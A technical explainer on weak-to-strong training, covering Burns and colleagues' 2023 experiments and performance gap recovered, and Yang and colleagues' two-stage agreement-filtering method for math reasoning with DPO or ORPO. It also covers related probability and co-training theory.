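# Training a Strong Model to Reason from a Weak Model's Answers by Keeping the Answers on Which Both Agree

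## Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Weak-to-strong training improves a capable AI model with answers from a less capable one. It is needed when someone has a strong language model and a set of questions it should learn to answer, but no answer key. A weaker model can attempt the questions, but it gets many of them wrong. Training on these answers might bring out abilities that the strong model already has, but it might also teach the strong model to repeat the weak one's mistakes.

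Researchers study this mainly because the weak model stands in for people supervising a model whose work they can't reliably judge. Companies shape their language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and training makes highly rated behaviour more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reader could reliably judge for safety or for faithfulness to the user's request. The OpenAI team proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the more capable system. Researchers can run such an experiment today and score it against true answers withheld from training. Anthropic's *Automated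 Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a recent experiment in the same terms.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with known answers in half and fine-tuned a small model on the first half. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples of a particular task.) This weak model then answered the questions in the second half, and its answers, right or wrong, became the weak labels. Next, the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on all the weak labels, a procedure that later researchers call full weak fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on the correct answers.

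Three test scores come out of this. The weak model's own accuracy is the weak floor. The accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers is the strong ceiling. The student usually lands somewhere between them, and the performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far up:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak floor) / (strong ceiling − weak floor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher, and it can exceed 1 because the ceiling is only the score that one kind of training reached.

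The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used in their original training spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot responses a human rater had preferred (reward modelling).

Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing. On the language datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a roughly GPT-2-level model typically recovered around half of the performance gap. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, and more than 40% only when teacher and student were close in size. Some large students trained by very weak chess teachers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. Students recovered the least, roughly 10%, on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies align their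 models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably scale badly to systems more capable than the people rating them.

### Copying errors or bringing out ability

It is surprising that the student beats the teacher at all, since it is trained to match the teacher's labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted those labels perfectly would reproduce all of the teacher's errors and have a PGR of zero.

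Burns and colleagues offer the explanation that the student has less to learn than it seems. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents in its weights whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only need to indicate which task is wanted, and flawed examples may be enough for that. On this account, the training elicits knowledge the student already has.

Their measurements show both processes. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which cannot happen without copying. For example, suppose a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Then the two share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at the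 best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which are unavailable in this setting.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit them. A small model's mistakes are apparently hard for a large pretrained model to learn from limited data. This is encouraging, but it is also where the analogy with human supervisors is weakest. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future system may find a human supervisor's errors much easier to predict than GPT-4 found those of a small model. Burns and colleagues raise this concern. They also worry that their students had already seen human-level work on similar tasks in their training text, which may have made the ability artificially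 easy to bring out.

They tested the second worry with image recognition. The students were vision models that had learned from pictures without labels, so they could not have already seen the answers. An older network called AlexNet supplied the weak labels. The two students recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, so the effect does not require prior exposure to the answers, at least in vision. To test the first worry, they ran initial experiments with simulated weak teachers that made different kinds of errors. The results suggested that students do better under plain training when the teacher's errors are hard to imitate, which gives the worry some support. The results also suggested that the confidence loss, a change to the training described next, can help even when the errors are easy to imitate.

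### A loss function that lets the student disagree

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the training rewards. A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy (CE), grows as the model's predicted probabilities move away from the label. Their auxiliary confidence loss adds a term that compares the student's prediction with a rounded version of itself:

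L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the probability that the student assigns to "yes" on question x, f_w(x) is the weak model's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training.

The formula trains the student on a weighted average of the weak model's probability and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the weak model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. This target raises the student's probability slightly, whereas training on the weak model's answer alone would lower it towards 0.3.

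A student could satisfy the added term by confidently answering "yes" to every question. The method guards against this by moving the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch round to "yes". This is reasonable for datasets with about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and the largest student, and the student copied fewer of the teacher's errors. With smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of them, but its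 average advantage was small enough to be chance (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, which also showed little benefit at this scale.

Burns and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful labels, keeping only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70 to 80%. The weak model's confidence was evidently not a good enough guide to which labels were correct.

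### Mathematical reasoning

The confidence loss depends on a short, fixed list of possible answers. A word problem can have any number as its answer, and the training example is a whole written solution, so there is no single yes-or-no probability to round and no known proportion of answers to balance. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) make this objection in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* and look for a method that suits open-ended problems.

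The experiments mainly used two standard datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and MATH contains competition problems graded into five levels of difficulty. On GSM8K, the weak model learned from 7,000 problems with correct solutions, the strong model received 7,000 other questions without solutions, and the test set had 1,319 problems. For MATH, the corresponding numbers were 6,000, 6,000 and 500.

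Models usually approach such problems with chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before stating a result. The steps and the final answer can differ in quality. For example, someone who adds two and two when the problem calls for multiplying them still gets 4. A simple program can compare final answers, but checking the steps takes a competent judge, so accuracy on these datasets usually means the share of final answers that are correct.

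Fine-tuning is one way to use a weak model's solutions, but there are others. In-context learning puts a few worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Preference optimization methods, such as DPO and ORPO, use pairs of responses to the same question and train the model to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning on answer rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the solutions whose answers match more likely. If the reference answers come from a weak model, some rewards go to wrong solutions.

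One pairing from Yang and colleagues illustrates PGR, with the seven-billion-parameter Llama2-7b as teacher and the seventy-billion-parameter Llama2-70b as student. The student is called strong because of what training can draw out of it. Before any training or examples, it solved only 18.35% of the GSM8K test problems, even when prompted to think step by step. The teacher solved 33.81%, which is the weak floor. Full weak fine-tuning raised the student's score to 42.38%. The best student trained on filtered data, which kept only the questions on which both models reached the same final answer, scored 63.76%.

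Yang and colleagues report PGRs of 22.47% and 78.53% for these two students. The strong ceiling is an inference from those figures, and both of them put it near 71.95%:

Full weak fine-tuning: (42.38 − 33.81) / (71.95 − 33.81) = 8.57 / 38.14 ≈ 22.47%

Filtered training: (63.76 − 33.81) / (71.95 − 33.81) = 29.95 / 38.14 ≈ 78.53%

Training on the unfiltered labels made the student better than its teacher but closed less than a quarter of the gap. The second figure is slightly inflated because 63.76% is the best result from several variants, and identifying the best variant required the test answers.

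PGR is also a poor guide for comparing teachers. When Mistral-7b, a better teacher with a floor of 59.51%, replaced Llama2-7b, the best student's accuracy rose to 68.39% but PGR fell to 71.38%. A higher floor leaves a smaller gap to recover, so each point gained changes PGR more. Yang and colleagues found the differences in PGR between teachers uninformative, so they rely on plain accuracy for most of their comparisons.

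### Distillation and self-improvement

Training a strong model on a weak model's answers resembles distillation, a more familiar method in which the teacher is the stronger model, as when GPT-4 writes solutions for Llama2-70b. In distillation, the only aim is imitation, because the student improves as it gets closer to its teacher. With a weak teacher, perfect imitation would be a failure, because the strong student would be no better than its teacher. A 2025 forum post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, calls training with a weak teacher "reverse distillation".

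In self-improvement, a model learns without a teacher by writing solutions to many problems and training on those whose final answer matches the answer key. The key is essential. Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which self-improvement without correct answers brought minimal gains or made the model worse.

Weak-to-strong experiments use correct answers to train the weak model and to score the results. Anyone who had 7,000 solved problems outside an experiment would train the strong model on them directly. The experimenters withhold these answers from the strong model because the weak model represents a person who has some competence but cannot provide a complete set of correct answers. The strong model therefore has to learn from the questions, the weak model's attempts at them, and whatever it can already work out for itself.

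## The two-stage method of keeping agreed answers and then learning from disagreements

Yang and colleagues train the strong model in two stages, neither of which checks training answers against an answer key. Stage I fine-tunes the strong model on the questions where its final answer matches the weak model's. Stage II returns to the full set of questions and treats the improved model's most frequent answer to each as probably correct. It uses those answers to decide which of the weak model's solutions the strong model should imitate and which it should avoid.

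The method needs a weak model that can already solve some of the problems, a strong model, and a list of questions. Yang and colleagues prepare the weak model by fine-tuning all of its weights on the solved half of the training data.

### Stage I: keeping the agreed answers

The weak model writes one solution to each question, with reasoning steps and a final answer. The strong model then solves the same questions by in-context learning, using four of the weak model's solutions, drawn at random, as worked examples in its prompt. Nobody has checked these solutions, so some may be wrong, but they still show the task and the format of a solution.

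A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares the two. Extraction is simple if every solution ends the same way. For arithmetic problems, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after "The answer is", and the solutions that Yang and colleagues print end with the same phrase. If the two answers match, the question and both solutions stay in the training data. If they differ, Stage I uses neither solution. Yang and colleagues call this form of agreement filtering "final answer consistency".

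The filter produces two training sets with the same questions and final answers but different reasoning. Yang and colleagues fine-tune three copies of the strong model on them:

- The weak-solution model trains on the weak model's kept solutions.
- The own-solution model trains on the strong model's kept solutions.
- The hybrid model trains on both sets, so it sees two solutions to every kept question.

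All three use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them. Yang and colleagues add these matrices to the attention and feed-forward layers throughout the network.

In an optional second round, the weak-solution model replaces the weak model, and the own-solution model replaces the strong model with its four examples. Each solves all the original questions, including those the filter dropped in the first round, without examples in its prompt. The program compares their answers and builds two new training sets from the matches. Fine-tuning the original strong model on these sets, rather than training the first-round models further, produces three new models.

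Yang and colleagues run two rounds on GSM8K and one on MATH. They describe the second round as optional because it can make the model worse when the kept answers contain too many errors or the model overfits.

On MATH, Yang and colleagues also trained on questions that failed the filter. The two models agreed on only 448 of the 6,000 questions with Gemma-2b as the weak model, and on 584 with Mistral-7b. Yang and colleagues considered this too little data to learn from, so they added randomly chosen questions on which the models disagreed, bringing the sets to 1,000 and 2,000 examples. More than half of each set had therefore failed the agreement test. The same shortage is likely when the method is used on other hard problems.

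### Why the solutions come from two sources

Yang and colleagues rely on agreement because two models trained on different data are less likely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, especially when the answer could be any number. Comparing a model with a near copy of itself would remove few errors, since both would tend to make the same ones.

The second round meets this condition less well than the first. Yang and colleagues argue that the weak-solution and own-solution models still differ, because one learned from the weak model's reasoning and the other mainly from the strong model's. But both start from the same strong model, and in the first round both trained on the same final answers. If one of those answers was wrong, both models have learned it and will probably agree on it again. The second round is therefore better suited to adding questions than to removing errors left by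 the first round.

Having two solutions per question also helps in Stage II, which needs varied attempts from a single model. The own-solution model often writes nearly the same solution every time, while the hybrid model's attempts differ more. Yang and colleagues therefore use the last hybrid model in Stage II, even when another of the three models scores higher when each gives a single answer.

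### Stage II: building pairs from the disagreements

Stage I does not use most of the weak model's mistakes. Stage II uses them as examples of what to avoid, relying on the hybrid model's majority answer to guess which solutions are mistaken.

The hybrid model solves each question ten times at temperature 1.0. Temperature controls the randomness of generation, and at 1.0 the model draws each next word or word fragment according to the probabilities it has learned. At temperature 0 it would always take the most probable one and write the same solution ten times. The majority answer a* is the final answer that appears most often among the n samples, and its share of them serves as the model's confidence:

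confidence = (number of samples whose final answer is a*) / n

Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of vote to improve a model's answers without training it. Stage II instead uses the vote to select training data.

Stage II discards a question if the confidence is below 0.6, so the majority answer must appear in at least six of the ten samples. Because the threshold is above one half, two answers can't tie for the majority on any question that is kept.

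For each remaining question, the ten samples divide into majority samples, which end in a*, and minority samples, which end in anything else. The procedure then compares the weak model's original solution with a*:

- If the weak solution's final answer equals a*, the weak solution is the chosen response, and a randomly drawn minority sample is the rejected response.
- If the weak solution's final answer differs from a*, the weak solution is the rejected response, and a randomly drawn majority sample is the chosen response.

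The rule produces no pair when all ten samples agree with each other and with the weak model, because there is no minority sample to reject. It can always form a pair when the weak model disagrees with a confident majority. The easiest questions therefore tend to drop out, and the weak model's apparent mistakes make up a larger share of the data.

Every pair contains one response from the weak model. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a related method that uses no weak model and instead trains a model to prefer its more consistent answers to its less consistent ones. Yang and colleagues argue against building pairs this way because the model already gives the chosen answer often and the rejected answer rarely, so training would mostly reinforce an existing ranking. This objection is not decisive, since *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* reports improvements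 on GSM8K and MATH, but it explains why Yang and colleagues keep using the weak model's solutions after the strong model has surpassed the weak one.

### The DPO loss

Yang and colleagues train the hybrid model on these pairs with either DPO or ORPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first fits a separate reward model to people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from its starting point.

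Their derivation begins with a reward r(x, y), a score for response y to question x. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half.

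Suppose that a language model π strikes the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to a reference model π_ref. Its probabilities then have a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the question, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The preference probability then contains only the two language models, and no separate reward model is necessary. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

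L_DPO = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

The symbols have these meanings in Stage II:

- x is the question, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected response.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y. The letter θ stands for the weights that training changes.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, whose weights stay fixed. This is typically the model from which training starts, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, which here means the hybrid model.
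- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. A larger β holds it closer.
- E is the average over all preference pairs.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Suppose training then makes the chosen response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected response e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 times as likely. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47.

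Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. The step is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, if the rejected response loses probability faster. This is a drawback in mathematics, where the model has to write out the chosen kind of solution in full.

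### How ORPO differs

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response to the comparison between the two responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, developed it after observing that fine-tuning on chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely. Their loss for one pair is:

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_SFT is the usual fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, and it falls only when that response becomes more likely. L_OR compares the two responses, and λ sets its weight:

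L_OR = −log σ( log [odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x)] ), where odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

In this formula, P(y|x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or word fragments), not the probability of the whole response, which would be tiny for a long solution. Length alone therefore does not lower a response's score.

For example, suppose P is 0.9 for the chosen response and 0.75 for the rejected one. The odds are 9 and 3, their ratio is 3, and L_OR = −log σ(log 3) = −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29. L_SFT is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. With λ = 0.5, the total loss is about 0.25.

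ORPO uses no reference model, so only one model needs to be in memory. Hong and colleagues designed it to replace the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by preference training. Yang and colleagues nevertheless apply it to a model already fine-tuned in Stage I.

### One corrected mistake and one shared mistake

Yang and colleagues illustrate Stage II with a question about roommates. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many as Bob. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15. The correct answer is 2 × 10 + 5 = 25.

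Suppose that in Stage I the strong model, with four examples in its prompt, answers 25. This differs from the weak model's answer, so the filter drops the question and discards both the correct solution and the wrong one.

Stage II uses the same question again. Yang and colleagues show two of the hybrid model's sampled solutions, both ending in 25. One doubles 10 and adds 5, and the other substitutes 10 for x in the expression 2x + 5. Suppose eight of the ten samples end in 25 and two in 15. The majority answer is then 25, with a confidence of 0.8, which is above the threshold. The weak model's answer of 15 differs from the majority answer, so its solution becomes the rejected response, and one of the eight ending in 25 becomes the chosen response. The two responses differ mainly in whether they double Bob's number, so training on this pair directly targets the weak model's mistake.

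If only five samples had ended in 25, Stage II would have discarded the question. If the weak model had answered 25, its solution would have been the chosen response, and one of the two samples ending in 15 would have been the rejected one.

The method has no such remedy when both models make the same mistake. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study of how small changes to grade-school math problems affect language models, gives an example. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

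If these had been the two models in Stage I, the filter would have kept the question with 185 as its answer. The hybrid model would then have trained on two solutions with the same false step, making 185 more likely to be the majority answer in Stage II. Suppose seven of its ten samples end in 185 and three in 190, the correct answer. The weak model's solution matches the majority, so it becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response comes from the three samples ending in 190. Stage II would then train the model away from the correct answer. The filter also keeps solutions that reach a correct answer through faulty steps, because it compares only final answers.

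### The complete procedure

The pseudocode below follows Yang and colleagues' method but omits the disagreeing questions they added on MATH. It checks whether the set of minority samples is empty because the pairing rule would then have nothing to reject.

```
INPUTS
  G       solved problems, used only to prepare the weak model
  Q       questions without answers
  m, M    weak model, strong model
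  R       rounds of Stage I (2 for GSM8K, 1 for MATH)
  n = 10, tau = 0.6

PREPARATION
  m = finetune(m, G)
  for each q in Q:
      weak[q] = solve(m, q)
  examples = 4 random questions with their weak solutions
  for each q in Q:
      own[q] = solve(M, q, examples)

STAGE I
  A = copy of weak
  B = copy of own
  for round = 1 to R:
      K = all q in Q where answer(A[q]) == answer(B[q])
      M_weak   = finetune(M, A[q] for q in K)
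      M_own    = finetune(M, B[q] for q in K)
      M_hybrid = finetune(M, A[q] and B[q] for q in K)
      if round < R:
          for each q in Q:
              A[q] = solve(M_weak, q)
              B[q] = solve(M_own, q)

STAGE II
  pairs = empty list
  for each q in Q:
      S = n solutions from M_hybrid at temperature 1.0
      a = most frequent final answer in S
      majority = solutions in S with final answer a
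      minority = all other solutions in S
      if size(majority) / n < tau:
          skip q
      else if answer(weak[q]) == a:
          if minority is not empty:
              add (q, chosen = weak[q],
                      rejected = random(minority)) to pairs
      else:
          add (q, chosen = random(majority),
                  rejected = weak[q]) to pairs
  return preference_train(M_hybrid, pairs)    # DPO or ORPO
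```

Yang and colleagues used these training settings:

| Setting | Stage I | Stage II with DPO | Stage II with ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| Passes through the data | 2 on GSM8K, 3 on MATH | 1 | 1 |
| Values tried | weight decay of 0 and 0.01 | none listed | λ of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 |

Weight decay is a penalty that keeps the trained weights small. The batch size in Stage I was 8. The training details don't include a value of β for DPO, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

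Although the loop never consults an answer key for the questions in Q, correct answers still enter the experiments in several places:

- The weak model learns from solved problems. Yang and colleagues avoid this step in a later experiment on OlympicArena, a harder set of science and mathematics questions, by using a weak model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions.
- Someone has to choose among the values tried for weight decay and λ. Yang and colleagues don't describe how they chose, and their data has no separate validation set. Choosing by test accuracy would use correct answers, as stopping at the best moment did for Burns and colleagues. The OlympicArena experiment reuses the GSM8K settings.
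- The number of rounds depends on how accurate the kept answers are. Yang and colleagues stopped after one round on MATH because that accuracy was low, which they could know only from the answer key.
- The number of disagreeing examples added on MATH depends on the weak model's measured accuracy.
- The case for carrying the hybrid model into Stage II rests partly on its pass@10 score, the share of test questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers is correct.

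## When agreement indicates a correct answer and when a student copies errors

Stage I trains the strong model on all the answers the two models agree on. Its success depends on how many of those answers are correct and on whether the strong model learns to copy the incorrect ones. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how many are correct. It is harder to predict whether a student will copy the errors, and researchers who made different assumptions have reached different conclusions.

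### The purity of an agreed set

Purity is the share of the kept answers that are correct. The calculation below is a simplified illustration, not a published result. Suppose the weak model is right with probability p and the strong model is independently right with probability q, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability m.

Both models are right with probability pq, and their answers then match, since each question has one correct answer. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), and their answers match in a share m of those cases. The purity is therefore:

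purity = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)m)

If a weak model has 25% accuracy, a strong model has 56%, and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.25 × 0.56 = 14% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.75 × 0.44 = 33%.

A weak model that guesses on a test with four options per question gets 25% right. Two wrong answers picked at random from the three wrong options match one time in three, so m = 1/3. Both models are right on 14% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 11%, so the filter keeps 25% of the questions, and 0.14 / 0.25 = 56% of the kept answers are correct. This equals the strong model's own accuracy. The filter adds nothing here because a guess matches the strong model's answer one time in four, whether that answer is right or wrong.

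Wrong answers to an open-ended question can differ in many more ways. With m = 0.06, the models give the same wrong answer on only about 2% of the questions, and purity rises to 0.14 / 0.16 ≈ 0.88 even though the weak model is no more accurate than before. The models also agree less often, on 16% of the questions instead of 25%, so a high rate of agreement is not a sign of high purity.

Dividing the correct matches by the incorrect ones shows when the weak model helps:

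purity / (1 − purity) = [p / (1 − p)] × [q / (1 − q)] / m

Let p be the weak model's accuracy and m the chance that the two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The agreed answers are correct more often than the strong model's answers as a whole only if m is smaller than p / (1 − p). This threshold is 1/3 for a weak model with 25% accuracy and 1/9 for one with 10% accuracy, so even a very inaccurate weak model can be useful if the models' wrong answers seldom coincide. If the weak model is right more than half the time, keeping only the agreed answers always raises the share that are correct under these assumptions, because m can't exceed 1.

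### Shared difficulty and shared misconceptions

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The weak model solves 45% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, and the strong model solves 92% and 20%. Their overall accuracies are still 25% and 56%. With m = 0.06 for both groups, overall purity is about 0.90, slightly higher than before.

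That average is misleading because 99% of the kept answers to easy questions are correct, but only 18% of those to hard questions are. The filter also keeps few hard questions, so the strong model mostly trains on questions it could already solve.

Shared misconceptions lower average purity more, because they raise m. In the kiwi problem, for example, both models subtracted the five small kiwis. Suppose a shared misconception leads both models to the same wrong answer on a quarter of the questions that both get wrong, and their answers match with probability 0.06 on the rest. Then m = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.06 ≈ 0.295, and purity falls from 0.88 to 0.59. An open-ended format makes coincidental matches rare, but it doesn't prevent matches caused by shared misconceptions.

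### False agreement between two judges

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) work out the effect of correlated errors for a simpler task, in which two models judge whether fixed claims are true. They consider only the false claims. Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates, not their accuracies, so each is the probability that one model accepts a false claim. False agreement, FA, is the probability that both accept the same false claim. There is no m, because two wrong verdicts on a yes-or-no question always match.

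If the errors were independent, FA would be p₁p₂. The covariance of the errors measures the departure from independence and equals FA − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two errors, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives their correlation ρ. Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so FA is at most min(p₁, p₂).

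Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, the models falsely agree on 0.5% of the false claims. If the more accurate model errs only where the other does, false agreement rises to 5%, and by the formula the correlation is about 0.69. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text answers, false agreement would be 2.1%. Disagreement would then expose 57% of the more accurate model's errors, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

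A checker with less correlated errors can still be worse if it makes more of them. Suppose the model with 5% errors could have either of two partners. One errs on 10% of false claims with a correlation of 0.2, which gives false agreement of 1.8%. The other errs on 20% with a correlation of 0.15, which gives 2.3%. This matters in weak-to-strong training, where the partner is less accurate by design. Calculating ρ or m requires the true answers, so someone without them can't use these formulas to check a particular agreed set.

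### Co-training

Researchers were using two predictors to supervise each other long before large language models. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified university web pages using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Each page has two kinds of information, or views: the words on the page itself (x₁) and the words in the links that point to it (x₂). The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a faculty member, and so does a link that reads "my advisor". Co-training trains a separate classifier on each view, and each classifier labels new pages for the other to learn from.

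Their guarantee rests on two assumptions about the views. Each view must be sufficient by itself, so that some function f₁ of the page's words and some function f₂ of the link's words both give the correct label for every page that can occur. The views must also be conditionally independent given the label. For every pair (x̂₁, x̂₂) that can occur,

Pr[x₁ = x̂₁ | x₂ = x̂₂] = Pr[x₁ = x̂₁ | f₂(x₂) = f₂(x̂₂)]

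and the same must hold with the views exchanged. In other words, for someone who already knows that a page belongs to a faculty member, the wording of the links gives no further information about the wording of the page. The views can still be strongly related overall, because both depend on the label.

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these assumptions, co-training can raise any weakly useful predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy using only unlabelled examples. A predictor is weakly useful if it labels a non-negligible share of pages positive and those pages are actually positive noticeably more often than average. The proof also requires a type of classifier that can learn from randomly mislabelled examples.

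*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that random mislabelling follows from the independence assumption. Under this assumption, among pages with the same true label, the link classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the words on the page, so they are random noise for the classifier that learns from those words.

A student has no reason to copy random noise. Suppose a teacher mislabels a share α of yes-or-no examples at random and the student errs on a share e. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

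disagreement = e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α = α + (1 − 2α)e

When 10% of the labels are wrong (α = 0.1), a student that errs on 5% of the examples disagrees with 14% of the labels, and a perfect student disagrees with 10%. As long as α is below one half, any change that reduces the student's disagreement with the labels also reduces its error rate.

Blum and Mitchell doubted that their independence assumption is as plausible as it looks. It looks plausible because different people write a page and the links to it. But it also implies that the unlabelled pages almost determine the classification by themselves, since only four labellings fit such data: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative.

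*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proves a result closer to agreement filtering. It bounds a classifier's error using only how often it disagrees with a second classifier on unlabelled data, and either classifier may decline to answer. If the first classifier disagrees on a share d of the examples that the second gives a particular label, counting only those the first also answers, then with enough data the first classifier's error rate on that class is at most d / (1 − 2d). Disagreement of 10% therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 12.5%. The guarantee requires d to be below one half for every label, and a few labelled examples are still needed to rule out that both classifiers have swapped the labels. It also assumes conditional independence, which Dasgupta and colleagues describe as at best approximately true in practice.

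None of these guarantees applies directly to two language models, because both models receive the same question. In the notation of co-training, x₁ = x₂, and Blum and Mitchell mention this as a case where unlabelled data may provide no useful information. Any benefit has to come from differences between the models. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) offers some support for this, since it attributes the success of such methods to classifiers with different biases, which can result from different learning algorithms as well as different views. Language models trained on similar text may not differ enough to provide this benefit.

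Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be the events that the first and second classifiers are confident that an example is positive. Among the positive examples, the probability that exactly one classifier is confident must be at least ε times the probability that both are or the probability that neither is, whichever is smaller:

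Pr(exactly one of S₁, S₂) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both), Pr(neither)]

One classifier can then always teach the other on some examples. In one illustration, the examples form clusters, and each cluster in one view is associated with only three clusters in the other. A correct label spreads from cluster to cluster over many rounds, whereas under full independence a single round is enough.

This proof requires classifiers that are never confidently wrong. Balcan and colleagues also estimated what happens when a small share of the links between the views join examples with different labels. At first, coverage (the share of positive examples the classifiers have reached) grows exponentially while purity falls steadily. Once few positive examples remain to be reached, purity can fall rapidly. The second round of Stage I carries a similar risk.

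### How a student can correct its teacher

A weak language model's errors are not random noise. It may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, for reasons to do with the question. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can nevertheless end up more accurate than its labels. Their teacher labels some examples, with some errors, and gives no label to the rest. They distinguish two effects:

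- Pseudolabel correction: on the examples that the teacher labelled, the student makes fewer errors than the teacher.
- Coverage expansion: the student does well on the examples that the teacher left unlabelled, although they played no part in training.

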